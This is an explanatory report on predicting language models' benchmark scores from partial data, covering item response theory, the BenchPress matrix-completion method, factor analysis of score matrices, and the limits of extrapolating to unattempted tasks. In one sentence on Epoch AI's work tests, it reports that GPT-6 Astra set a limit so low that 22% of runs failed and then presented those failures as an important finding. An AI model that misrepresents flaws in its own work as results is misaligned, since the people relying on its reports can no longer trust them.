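| Nested IRT with three abilities | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

IRT helps most when there are very few answers. The extra abilities make almost no difference in interpolation, as one would expect, since items from one task mostly call on the same skills. They matter more in extrapolation, where they can also make predictions worse. A version with three abilities but no nested general ability did rather poorly with one calibration task and better with more tasks and items.

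### Completing a matrix of scores

IRT needs the result on every item, but many published tables give only totals, which matrix completion can use. BenchPress, the method Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, predicts each missing score in four steps.

It first converts every percentage s to its logit, log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of mistakes, adds 0.75. Next, it standardises each benchmark by subtracting the average of the known logits and dividing by their standard deviation. The invented matrix then looks like this, with Dogwood's 60% in chemistry treated as an ordinary score:

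| Model | Algebra | Chemistry | Contracts | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.48 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Birch | 0.27 | 0.36 | −0.29 | 0.11 |
| Cedar | −1.20 | −1.28 | −1.05 | −1.18 |
| Dogwood | −0.54 | −0.49 | ? | −0.52 |

The third step fits a formula with four parts:

prediction = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The overall level is the average of all known scores. The model offset is how far the model's average is from that level, and the benchmark offset is how far the benchmark's average is from it. The last part corrects for model-task interaction, with u₁ and u₂ describing the model and v₁ and v₂ describing the benchmark.

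Standardising set every benchmark's average to 0, so the overall level and the benchmark offset are both 0. Without the correction, the forecast for Dogwood on contracts is Dogwood's average standardised score, −0.52. To convert this back to a percentage, we use the average of the contracts logits, 0.484, and their standard deviation, 0.270. The forecast logit is 0.484 − 0.52 × 0.270, or about 0.345, which is a score of 58.5%.

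The simpler rule of subtracting 6.7 points from the other models' average gave 55%. BenchPress forecasts a higher score because the contracts scores are closer together. Being half a standard deviation below average puts Dogwood about three points below average in contracts, but more than six points below in algebra.

BenchPress finds the correction using alternating least squares. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large values keeps the correction small unless the data clearly support a larger one. BenchPress averages the results of ten runs from random starting points.

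With BenchPress's penalty, the correction from the fit moves Dogwood's forecast by less than a tenth of a point. The fit captures that Birch does worse in contracts than its average implies and that Cedar does better. But Dogwood's two known results are both so close to its own average that they don't show which model it resembles.

A larger matrix might give Dogwood more distinctive numbers. Suppose Dogwood's u₁ and u₂ were 0.6 and −0.2, and contracts had 0.5 and 0.3. The correction would be 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.24, and the forecast would rise from 58.5% to 60.1%.

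BenchPress gives every known score equal weight, so Dogwood's chemistry score from 20 items counts as much as Ash's from 200. IRT handles this better because its estimate stays closer to the prior when there are fewer answers.

### How many numbers does a model need?

The correction uses two numbers per model and two per benchmark, so it is a matrix of rank 2. A score matrix has low rank if a few such numbers per model and benchmark reproduce most of it. Matrix completion depends on this property, because if every benchmark measured something unrelated to the others, we couldn't infer missing scores from known ones.

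A single factor explains almost 70% of the variance in Krumdick and colleagues' complete matrix. They also ran a parallel analysis, which compares each factor with those that random data of the same size would produce, and up to three factors explained more variance than their random counterparts. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

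These shares depend on which models are in the matrix. Krumdick and colleagues include models ranging from half a billion parameters to large commercial ones. Overall strength accounts for much of the difference between models that far apart, but should account for less among models of similar strength.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos couldn't analyse their whole matrix this way because most of it is empty, so they looked for blocks in which every model has a score on every benchmark.

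| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by one factor | By two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in every block, but the blocks are small. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions, so a few factors will always explain much of the variance. In a block of random numbers for six models and thirteen benchmarks, the first factor would typically explain a little under half of the variance, and the first two together about two-thirds. The first factor in the real data explains far more than it would in random numbers. The second adds only 6 to 13 percentage points, and a second factor would explain some variance even in random numbers. The blocks are therefore good evidence for one strong factor and much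 weaker evidence for another.

Predicting hidden scores gives better evidence for the second factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a standard method called Soft-Impute, which fills the gaps with guesses, finds the closest matrix of a chosen rank, replaces the guesses with that matrix's values and repeats. They tried several ranks, and rank 2 gave the lowest error on the hidden scores.

Near-copies of a model could have produced this result, so they repeated the test with the 17 newest models removed from the training data as a group, predicting each one's scores from older models and part of its own results. Rank 2 was still best with logits, but with raw scores none of the first three ranks was clearly best. Rank 2 is a sensible setting for this matrix, but the tests don't establish whether models really differ in two main ways.

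### What the two factors mean

Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the first factor as general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction and with broadly similar weights, and models' scores on it have a rank correlation of 0.89 with their average standardised scores. The second factor contrasts long-context and coding benchmarks with benchmarks of competition mathematics and web search by agents. Models' ranking on this factor does not follow their overall strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank above the much newer GPT-5.5.

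They computed both factors from the filled-in matrix, in which the method had predicted more than three-quarters of the cells. They checked the first factor against published scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it. They describe no such check for the second.

The second factor, which looks like relative strength in coding, may partly reflect the difference between older and newer benchmarks. The five models at its coding end all came out between October 2024 and August 2025, while the benchmarks at the other end include two mathematics contests from 2026. Models from different periods also tend to have scores on different benchmarks, a pattern that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes in its own score matrix.

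*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the first factor may be an "illusory proxy for scale", meaning that it mostly tracks how many parameters a model has. *AI Cartography* (2026) also reports a dominant factor related to size, and finds it stable when the sample of items changes. But a single dimension did not fit the data, and grouping items by benchmark only partly explained the remaining variation. The statistical model still fitted well after items were randomly reassigned to benchmarks.

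It matters little for prediction whether the first factor is ability or size, as long as the two keep rising together. If specialised training made a small model unusually strong in one area, its known scores would be a poor guide to its other scores.

### Scores that someone chose to publish

Public matrices contain only the results that somebody chose to release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that scores reported by developers may be optimistic, but they give the share of such scores as about half in one place and four in five in another. If developers leave out unflattering results, the missing scores will tend to be lower than the pattern suggests. Testing predictions against hidden published scores cannot reveal this bias, because those scores were also selected for release.

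Sparse data also make benchmarks look more alike than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for each benchmark's closest match, requiring only five models in common, and found a median correlation of 0.97. With five models, about one unrelated pair of benchmarks in a hundred would reach a correlation of 0.96 by chance, and each benchmark had up to 132 possible partners. For example, GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web search, correlate at 0.99 across five leading models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this to the choice of models rather than to any real link between the tasks.

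Neither problem can explain the whole pattern. Krumdick and colleagues ran every model on every item themselves, so nobody chose which scores to report, and one factor still dominated. It is therefore fairly certain that a strong general factor exists, but less certain that the second factor and the close links between particular pairs of benchmarks are real.

### BenchPress's test on hidden scores

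Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from the other half and the rest of the matrix. They tried seven ways of transforming the scores with each of twelve prediction methods, and chose the settings for each on separate validation data. The main results were:

| Method | Median error in points | Share of hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 10.0 | 100% |
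| Benchmark's average, shifted by the model's overall strength | 8.2 | 100% |
| Soft-Impute with two factors | 5.1 | 100% |
| Regressions on the most closely related benchmarks | 4.7 | 79% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |

The second row uses raw scores and the others use logits. BenchPress has less than half the error of predicting the benchmark's average. It is only slightly more accurate than the better alternatives, and half of its predictions are off by more than 4.6 points.

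Most of the improvement comes from accounting for a model's general strength. One of the twelve methods, a factorisation that uses only positive numbers, worked best with a single factor. With logits, its median percentage error was 10.1%, compared with 15.6% for the benchmark's average and 7.8% for BenchPress. The single-factor method therefore achieved about 70% of BenchPress's improvement over the average, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

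BenchPress also did better than observational scaling laws, an approach that summarises each model by its scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks and fits a separate prediction for each target. That approach had a median error of 5.9 points with the eight best-covered benchmarks as the fixed set. It was at a disadvantage because its designers had nearly complete data, while more than three-quarters of this matrix is empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider observational scaling laws the better choice for predicting a model stronger than any in the matrix.

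The results on other matrices are similar, but they show how much a low error depends on the data. On HELM, a public collection of language-model results, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points. Always guessing the benchmark's median had an error of 4.1 points, so these scores were already easy to predict. On Every Eval Ever, a community store of results, BenchPress's error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for guessing the median. On an August 2026 update of the original matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

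*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a newer alternative to fitting a formula to each matrix. This network is trained in advance on artificial matrices and predicts the missing entries in a new matrix without further training. Its tests include the BenchPress matrix, where it is given each new model's known scores on up to fifteen selected benchmarks. A model may have fewer known scores than selected benchmarks because some of its results are unpublished.

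### When models answered different questions

BenchPress uses only the total score, and IRT works well only if many models answered the same items. Real records often suit neither method. For example, one developer may have tested its model on 50 chemistry questions and another on 50 different ones. Helm and colleagues call such data unpaired, and their method uses the text of the models' responses to make up for the lack of shared items.

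The method turns each question and each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To compare two models, it pairs every response from one with every response from the other. It then averages how similar the responses are, giving more weight to pairs whose questions are alike:

similarity = Σ(question similarity × response similarity) / Σ(question similarity)

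Suppose Dogwood has answered one question about leases, and Birch has answered a similar lease question and an unrelated algebra question. Dogwood's question has a similarity of 0.9 to Birch's lease question and 0.1 to the algebra question. The corresponding response similarities are 0.8 and 0.2. The average response similarity, weighted by question similarity, is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.74. A plain average would give 0.5 because it would count the algebra response as much as the lease response.

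The method uses these similarities to place every model at a point in an eight-dimensional space, so that models with similar responses lie close together. It predicts a model's score on a task from its five nearest neighbours' scores on that task, giving closer neighbours more weight. The model doesn't need to have answered anything from the target task, since its responses to other tasks are enough to place it.

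Helm and colleagues tested this method on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. They gave each model its own sample of questions. The baseline was the model's score so far if it had answered some items from the target task, and a version of BenchPress if it had answered none. They also tested a blend of the new method and the applicable baseline. The errors are mean absolute errors (MAEs) in percentage points.

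| Data and known results | Score so far, or BenchPress | New method | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 1 answer on the target task | 29.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| HELM, 8 answers | 9.2 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| HELM, no answers, 10 models | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM, no answers, 93 models | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, 1 answer | 22.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Every Eval Ever, 8 answers | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, no answers, 10 models | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
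| Every Eval Ever, no answers, 45 models | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The new method helps most when data are scarce. With all 93 HELM models, it had almost no advantage over BenchPress, and the blend was better on only nine of the 18 tasks. On Every Eval Ever, the blend beat BenchPress on all 16 tasks even with every model included. IRT did badly on HELM, with an error of about 34 points after eight answers, but this was a one-parameter version with few shared items to learn from. This result doesn't conflict with the good results Krumdick and colleagues got from complete data.

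BenchPress's errors in this table are much larger than the 4.6 points in its own test because the table reports means rather than medians, only half of the model-task pairs had known results, and those results came from samples of questions. Helm and colleagues also removed related models by the same developer when fitting the new method.

The models' estimated positions provably become more accurate as each model answers more questions, even if no two models answer the same question. The guarantee weakens quickly as the questions become less alike, and halving the average similarity between two models' questions quadruples the bound on the error.

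The method's main practical limit is that it needs the responses themselves, which most large public leaderboards don't release. When responses are available, the method is cheap to run. Embedding all the text for the Every Eval Ever test took about 13 minutes and cost less than $2.

### Other models must have taken the target task

All of these methods can predict a new model's score on a task it has never attempted, but only if other models have attempted it. IRT estimates each item's difficulty from those models' answers. BenchPress needs their scores to calculate the benchmark's average and spread, and Helm and colleagues' method needs the neighbours' scores.

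Predictions also improve when more models have known scores on the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 23 well-covered benchmarks and hid all but a few models' scores on one benchmark at a time. The median error was 5.8 points with five scores left, 5.0 with ten, and 4.7 with twenty, so most of the benefit came from the first ten models.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* adds that these methods assume "stable task identities". If a benchmark's organisers replace its questions, the old scores may no longer show how hard it is, and the new edition starts with an empty column. The software repair column in the invented matrix is also empty, so there are no item difficulties to freeze and no average from which to measure Dogwood's offset.

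## Why tasks the model has not attempted are harder to predict

Other models' results show how hard a task is, but not how far a new model will depart from the usual pattern on it. In interpolation, the predictor can estimate that departure directly from some of the new model's own answers to the task, whereas in extrapolation it has to infer the departure from the model's results on other tasks.

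### The four parts of a score

We can write a model's score on a task as a sum:

score = overall mean + model strength + task difficulty + model-task interaction

BenchPress fits the same four parts, and *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* compares their sum with and without the interaction. Task difficulty here is the task's average minus the overall mean, so easy tasks have positive values.

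In the invented matrix, Ash, Birch and Cedar average 68.3% over algebra, chemistry and contracts. Cedar's average is 13.3 points below that overall average, and the average for contracts is 6.7 points below it. If scores depended only on model strength and task difficulty, Cedar would score 68.3 − 13.3 − 6.7, or 48.3%, in contracts. It actually scored 55%, and the difference of +6.7 points is its interaction with contracts. The interaction is −3.3 points for both Ash and Birch.

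Dogwood also has an interaction with contracts, but nobody has observed it. Strength and difficulty give a forecast of 55%, and the true score will differ from that by the size of the interaction.

### What more testing can reduce

Suppose Dogwood answers some contracts items. Each answer depends on all four parts together, so the predictor can estimate their total without separating them. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is Dogwood's true success rate and n is the number of items. Four times as many items halve the error, so only the supply of items limits how small it can get.

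In extrapolation, the predictor can learn the task's difficulty from other models and Dogwood's strength from other tasks. It can also learn something about the interaction if, for example, models that do well in chemistry for their strength tend to do badly in contracts. Let σ be the standard deviation of the interaction, and let R² be the share of its variance that results on other tasks explain. The error that remains has a standard deviation of

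σ × √(1 − R²)

This is a floor, because more algebra and chemistry items can't reveal the part of Dogwood's contracts score that is unrelated to them.

A cold start adds uncertainty about difficulty, because no model has attempted the task. If τ is the standard deviation of difficulty across tasks, the total becomes

√(τ² + σ²(1 − R²))

The following hypothetical figures assume an interaction of 8 points (σ = 8), half of its variance predictable (R² = 0.5), a difficulty spread of 15 points (τ = 15) and a model that gets 70% of the target task's items right.

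| Situation | Source of the error | Standard deviation | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation from 1,024 items | Which items came up | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Interpolation from 128 items | Which items came up | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Extrapolation | Unexplained interaction | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Cold start | Unexplained interaction and difficulty | 16.0 | 12.8 |

The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes the average absolute error about 0.8 times the standard deviation. It also treats the revealed items as a random sample and measures errors against the model's true success rate, so it excludes the noise in any hidden score. The extrapolation row assumes exact knowledge of the model's strength and the task's difficulty. The cold-start row assumes that the interaction is still half predictable, which is optimistic when no model has attempted the task.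 If none of it were predictable, the cold-start error would rise only from 12.8 to 13.6 points, because most of the error comes from uncertainty about the task's difficulty.

Under these assumptions, about 66 contracts items would give as good an estimate as unlimited testing on other tasks. Finding more closely related tasks would raise R², but the error would fall slowly because it depends on the square root of 1 − R². Raising R² from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the expected error from 4.5 to 3.2 points, which only matches interpolation from 128 items. Matching interpolation from 1,024 items would require an R² of about 0.97.

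The model's general strength is also harder to estimate than the table implies, because the scores used to estimate it include interactions. An estimate of Dogwood's strength from algebra alone includes any special aptitude it has for algebra. If interactions have a standard deviation of 8 points, this adds an error with the same standard deviation, however many algebra items Dogwood answers. Averaging over 16 tasks with unrelated interactions reduces it to 8/√16, or 2 points.

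When we compare two models on the same task, the overall mean and the task's difficulty cancel out. So although a cold start makes it hard to predict whether Dogwood will score 40% or 70% in software repair, it doesn't make it harder to predict whether Dogwood will beat Birch, provided that the interactions are as predictable as before. But if Dogwood and Birch are equally strong in general, the comparison depends entirely on the interactions.

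### The gap in Krumdick and colleagues' data

Krumdick and colleagues measured both kinds of prediction on the same collection of models. The figures below are mean absolute errors (MAEs) in percentage points. The interpolation figures are repeated from the comparison of methods above.

| Items revealed | Interpolation within one task | Extrapolation to 112 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.4 | under 7 |
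| 128 | 3.4 | under 6 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. For interpolation, all the revealed items came from the task being predicted. For extrapolation, the predictor chose its items from a pool of 16 calibration tasks, so 16 items meant an average of one per task. The interpolation figures also use the way of choosing items that worked best for each method, while the extrapolation figures come from the nested model with three abilities in adaptive mode. The two columns average over different sets of tasks, and some tasks are much harder to predict than others.

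Both columns also include the chance error from scoring forecasts on 128 hidden items, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. We can roughly remove this chance error by assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that models typically get 70% to 80% of the items right. After 128 items, this correction lowers the interpolation error from 3.4 points to between 1 and 2, and the extrapolation error from 6 points to a little over 5. By this rough estimate, going from 16 to 128 items removes more than half of the interpolation error but less than a fifth of the extrapolation error. This is what we would expect from the derivation if most of the extrapolation error comes from interactions, though the estimate relies on two upper limits and an assumed accuracy.

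Krumdick and colleagues also repeated the test with random items and different numbers of calibration tasks. The nested model's extrapolation error fell as either the number of tasks or the number of items rose. Spreading a fixed number of items over more tasks also generally reduced the error.

The errors varied widely between tasks. With 16 calibration tasks and 16 revealed items, the hardest tasks to predict included SQuAD (questions about short passages), MATH (competition mathematics problems), and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The nested model was much more accurate than the single-ability model on MATH but less accurate on SQuAD. With 128 items, the nested model was better on every task, and its lead on MATH had grown. The error on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, had dropped a great deal, but SQuAD remained difficult to predict.

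These results suggest that a large interaction can still be predictable. A model that is unusually good at mathematics will usually show it on several tasks, so a predictor with enough varied items can detect it. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developer specialised for mathematics. Even with only 16 items, allowing for several abilities greatly reduced the error on that model. But for Microsoft's phi-4, the single-ability predictor was still much more accurate with 128 items.

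### An earlier test with graded difficulty

The gap was already visible in 2023 in models that are now obsolete. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. The results covered 313 subtasks and six model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Each record included the model's family and size, the subtask, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score.

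The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the score from the other entries. They then made the test progressively harder by hiding larger groups of related records.

| Records hidden together | What the predictor can still use |
|---|---|
| None, since single records are hidden at random | The same model on the same subtask, with more or fewer worked examples |
| All example counts for one model on one subtask | Other sizes of the model on that subtask |
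| All sizes of a family on one subtask, at one example count | The same family on that subtask, with other example counts |
| All sizes and example counts for a family on one subtask | The family on other subtasks, and other families on this one |
| A whole block of chosen families on chosen subtasks | The chosen families on other subtasks, and other families on the chosen ones |

The easiest version barely requires prediction, because if the records show a model's scores with one and with three worked examples, its score with two will usually be close to them. The last version is extrapolation as defined here, because the predictor has no results for the tested family on any of the target subtasks. Unlike the version before it, it hides many subtasks at once, so the predictor has fewer results to learn about the family from.

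Performance fell and became more variable as the splits got harder. The network explained more than 95% of the variance in scores when single records were missing at random, and 86% when the whole block was missing, so the unexplained share rose from less than 5% to 14%. If the spread of scores was the same in both tests, the typical error grew by at least two-thirds.

The 86% also differs from the R² in the formula for the floor because it covers all the variation in scores, including differences between easy and hard subtasks and between small and large models, which are easier to predict. A predictor could explain 86% of that total while explaining little of the interaction.

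Even the block test may be easier than predicting a truly unfamiliar task. The 313 subtasks came from 134 tasks, and the researchers ignored this grouping, so a hidden subtask could closely resemble revealed ones from the same task. In the split by family and subtask, predictions were more accurate when the training records included a similar subtask or a similar family. Failed predictions were often too high.

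### The same problems in fifteen languages

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, an October 2026 study, separates difficulty from interaction more directly. It uses 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Each template has 20 versions per language with different names and numbers, for a total of 30,000 questions. Because the mathematics is the same in every language, differences in scores between languages can't come from one test having harder problems.

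The researchers fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the AI model, the template, the language, and the interaction between AI model and language. They then added features of each language, such as how much web text exists in it and how much its grammar differs from that of English, and measured how much of the variation in each term these features explained.

The features removed 92% of the variance between languages, which made the uncertainty about a language's average difficulty about 72% smaller. They removed only 23% of the model-by-language variance. An R² of 0.23 leaves √0.77, or 88%, of the interaction's standard deviation, so the interaction became only about 12% smaller. (A second version of the analysis in the appendix gives 89% and 20%.)

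The remaining interaction was large, with a standard deviation of 0.58 on the logit scale, compared with 0.25 for the remaining differences between languages. A model expected to score 70% in a language would score about 57% if it fell one standard deviation below that expectation, and about 81% if it landed one above.

To test forecasts, the researchers removed every result in one language, refitted the statistical model and predicted the missing scores. This is a cold start, but the error for a particular model was 5.98 points, far below the 12.8 in the illustration. Cold-start error is much smaller when a description of the task predicts its difficulty. If language features had explained 92% of the difficulty spread in the illustration, the error would have fallen from 12.8 to 5.6 points. In the researchers' test, the predictor already had results for the same problems in 14 other languages,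 an advantage few new tasks offer.

The researchers then revealed results from a few templates in the missing language, with 20 questions from each. This moved the test gradually from extrapolation to interpolation.

| Templates revealed | Error for one model in the language | Error for the language's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 points | 3.17 points |
| 1 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 4.35 |
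| 5 | 5.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.73 | 1.44 |

Forecasts that used results from one or two templates were less accurate than forecasts that used none, probably because 20 versions of one problem are a poor sample of the task. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the sampling variance in a model's score, and a template's difficulty also varied between languages. A method that properly weighted so little evidence shouldn't become less accurate on average, so the result partly reflects how the researchers combined the new results with the old. With ten templates, the direct evidence was clearly better, which agrees with the derivation. But the 66 items in the illustration are assumed to be independent, and 66 variations on three problems would provide far less information.

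### Where interactions come from

Some interactions reflect what a developer wanted the model to do. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest because it had extra training in the subject. Other interactions come from the test conditions. In the multilingual study, a reply without a readable final answer counted as wrong, and the share of replies that followed the requested format ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi. A model may therefore lose points on one task because of its formatting rather than its arithmetic. Apertus-70B scored a surprisingly low 23% in English but averaged 58.5% in the other 14 languages, so it could evidently solve many of the problems.

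Another cause is uneven preparation for particular tests. Two models may be equally capable of learning a task, but one may have seen much more similar material during training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference. They first tested 61 models with at most 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks that came with practice examples. Then, for each benchmark, they gave every model the same further training on the practice examples and tested it again. This required 1,464 trained versions, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

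Kendall's τ measures how closely the models' rankings on two benchmarks agree. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

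The change was especially large for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74, so the earlier low agreement mostly reflected differences in preparation rather than a distinct ability. Benchmarks on the same subject had also disagreed before the training. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

After the models received equal extra training, a single factor explained 86% of the variance across all of them and 93% within a single family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the smaller factors in ordinary score matrices may reflect exposure to particular tasks rather than separate abilities. Among models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), those that predicted ordinary text better before the extra training also tended to perform better after it. This suggests that the common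 ranking was already present and did not arise only because the extra training made the models more alike.

The experiment is strong evidence that uneven preparation causes a large part of the interaction, at least for models of this size on short benchmarks, but it can't show that preparation causes all of it. Rankings still disagreed after the extra training, and the researchers left out six benchmarks where that training went wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range favours finding a single dominant factor.

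Equal preparation doesn't solve the forecasting problem for most users either. Someone deciding whether to use Dogwood on contracts wants to know how it performs with whatever gaps its preparation left. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for a predictor to identify those gaps.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Two models with similar overall scores can perform differently on particular tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single index of general capability, and it also tests models on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested, including these two, met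 the group's standard for employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, in which the score was the share of the requirements for an employee's work that the model's output met, not the percentage of right answers. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

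Under the four-part sum, how surprising a 17-point gap would be depends on whether we treat Epoch AI's set of work as one task or several. If we treat it as one task, with the 8-point interaction from the illustration, the difference between two equally strong models' scores would have a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or 11.3 points. About 13% of such pairs would differ by 17 points or more. But averaging over separate tasks should cancel out much of the interaction. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. If the interactions on those tasks were unrelated, the standard deviation would be only 3.4 points. A 17-point gap would then be very unlikely, unless interactions on this kind of work are much larger than 8 points or the tasks share some demand that Claude Fable 5.2 handles better.

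The evidence for a lasting difference between the two companies' models is weak. In October, their earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65% on the work tasks. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes the set a better guide to their remaining weaknesses, but less representative of all the group's work.

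Other tests of professional work can favour the other model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it bad at software engineering. A model can be strong at some kinds of professional work and weak at others, so its result on one collection of tasks is an uncertain guide to its result on another.

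Two similar models can change order even on ordinary benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These scores are on the index's own scale, not percentages, so they can't be compared with the 17-point gap at work.

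### When general ability is enough

The gap between interpolation and extrapolation is arguably small for ordinary benchmarks. One factor explains almost 70% of the variance in Krumdick and colleagues' matrix, and most of the remaining differences need not matter to someone who only wants a rough score. After 16 items, their extrapolation error was under 7 points, not much worse than the 5.4 points for interpolation within one task. A user with a very small testing budget might reasonably prefer a rough forecast for 112 tasks to a slightly better one for a single task.

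Zhu did not find a separate factor for professional work, which also gives this view some support. If the same were true of work in general, a predictor would need little more than a model's overall standing.

How much the interaction matters depends partly on the decision. With σ = 8 and no information about the interactions, a model that is generally 25 points stronger than another would score lower on a task about 1% of the time. If it were only 5 points stronger, it would score lower about a third of the time. People choosing between the leading models usually face a small gap like this, because those models have similar overall scores.

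Prediction accuracy also depends on whether the new task resembles the ones in the matrix. Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks, such as extended dialogue or planning over many steps, may require abilities that are poorly represented in their collection of mostly short questions. Their error of under 6 points is good evidence about similar short benchmarks but much weaker evidence about a week of legal work, where both the size of the interaction and the share of it that other tasks explain could be quite different.

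## Predicting results on tasks that no model has attempted

When a task's column in the score matrix is empty, like software repair in the invented matrix, neither matrix completion nor ordinary item response theory (IRT) can fill it. Observational scaling laws also can forecast a model's score only on a benchmark that already has results, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The predictor instead has to work out from each item's wording how hard it is for each model.

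Test designers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer described the linear logistic test model, which replaces an item's difficulty in IRT with a weighted sum of its features:

δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The weights come from items that people have already answered. If each step of a calculation adds 0.5 to the difficulty and each technical term adds 0.3, an unattempted item with three steps and two technical terms has a predicted difficulty of 2.1. The method works only if the features mean the same thing on new items as on old ones. For AI tests, researchers have tried using ratings of the abilities that an item demands and embeddings of its text as features.

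### Rating what an item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* was a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. It introduces 18 rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand that a task makes, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences.

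The other two rubrics cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality measures how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume measures how much work the item involves. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though none of the additions is harder. A nineteenth number, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and is highest for open questions with no answer options.

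One example item is a logic puzzle with four statements about how five groups overlap. The solver must work out what follows about the first group and the last. This puzzle may be at level 4 for logical reasoning but at level 0 for understanding other people's minds. To keep the scales comparable, the researchers used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer an item at level l, or about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They did not measure these proportions.

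GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 50 sampled items per rubric, with three people rating each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. People outside the project might agree with GPT-4o less than these researchers did. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3 led to similarly good forecasts, while those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B led to moderately worse ones.

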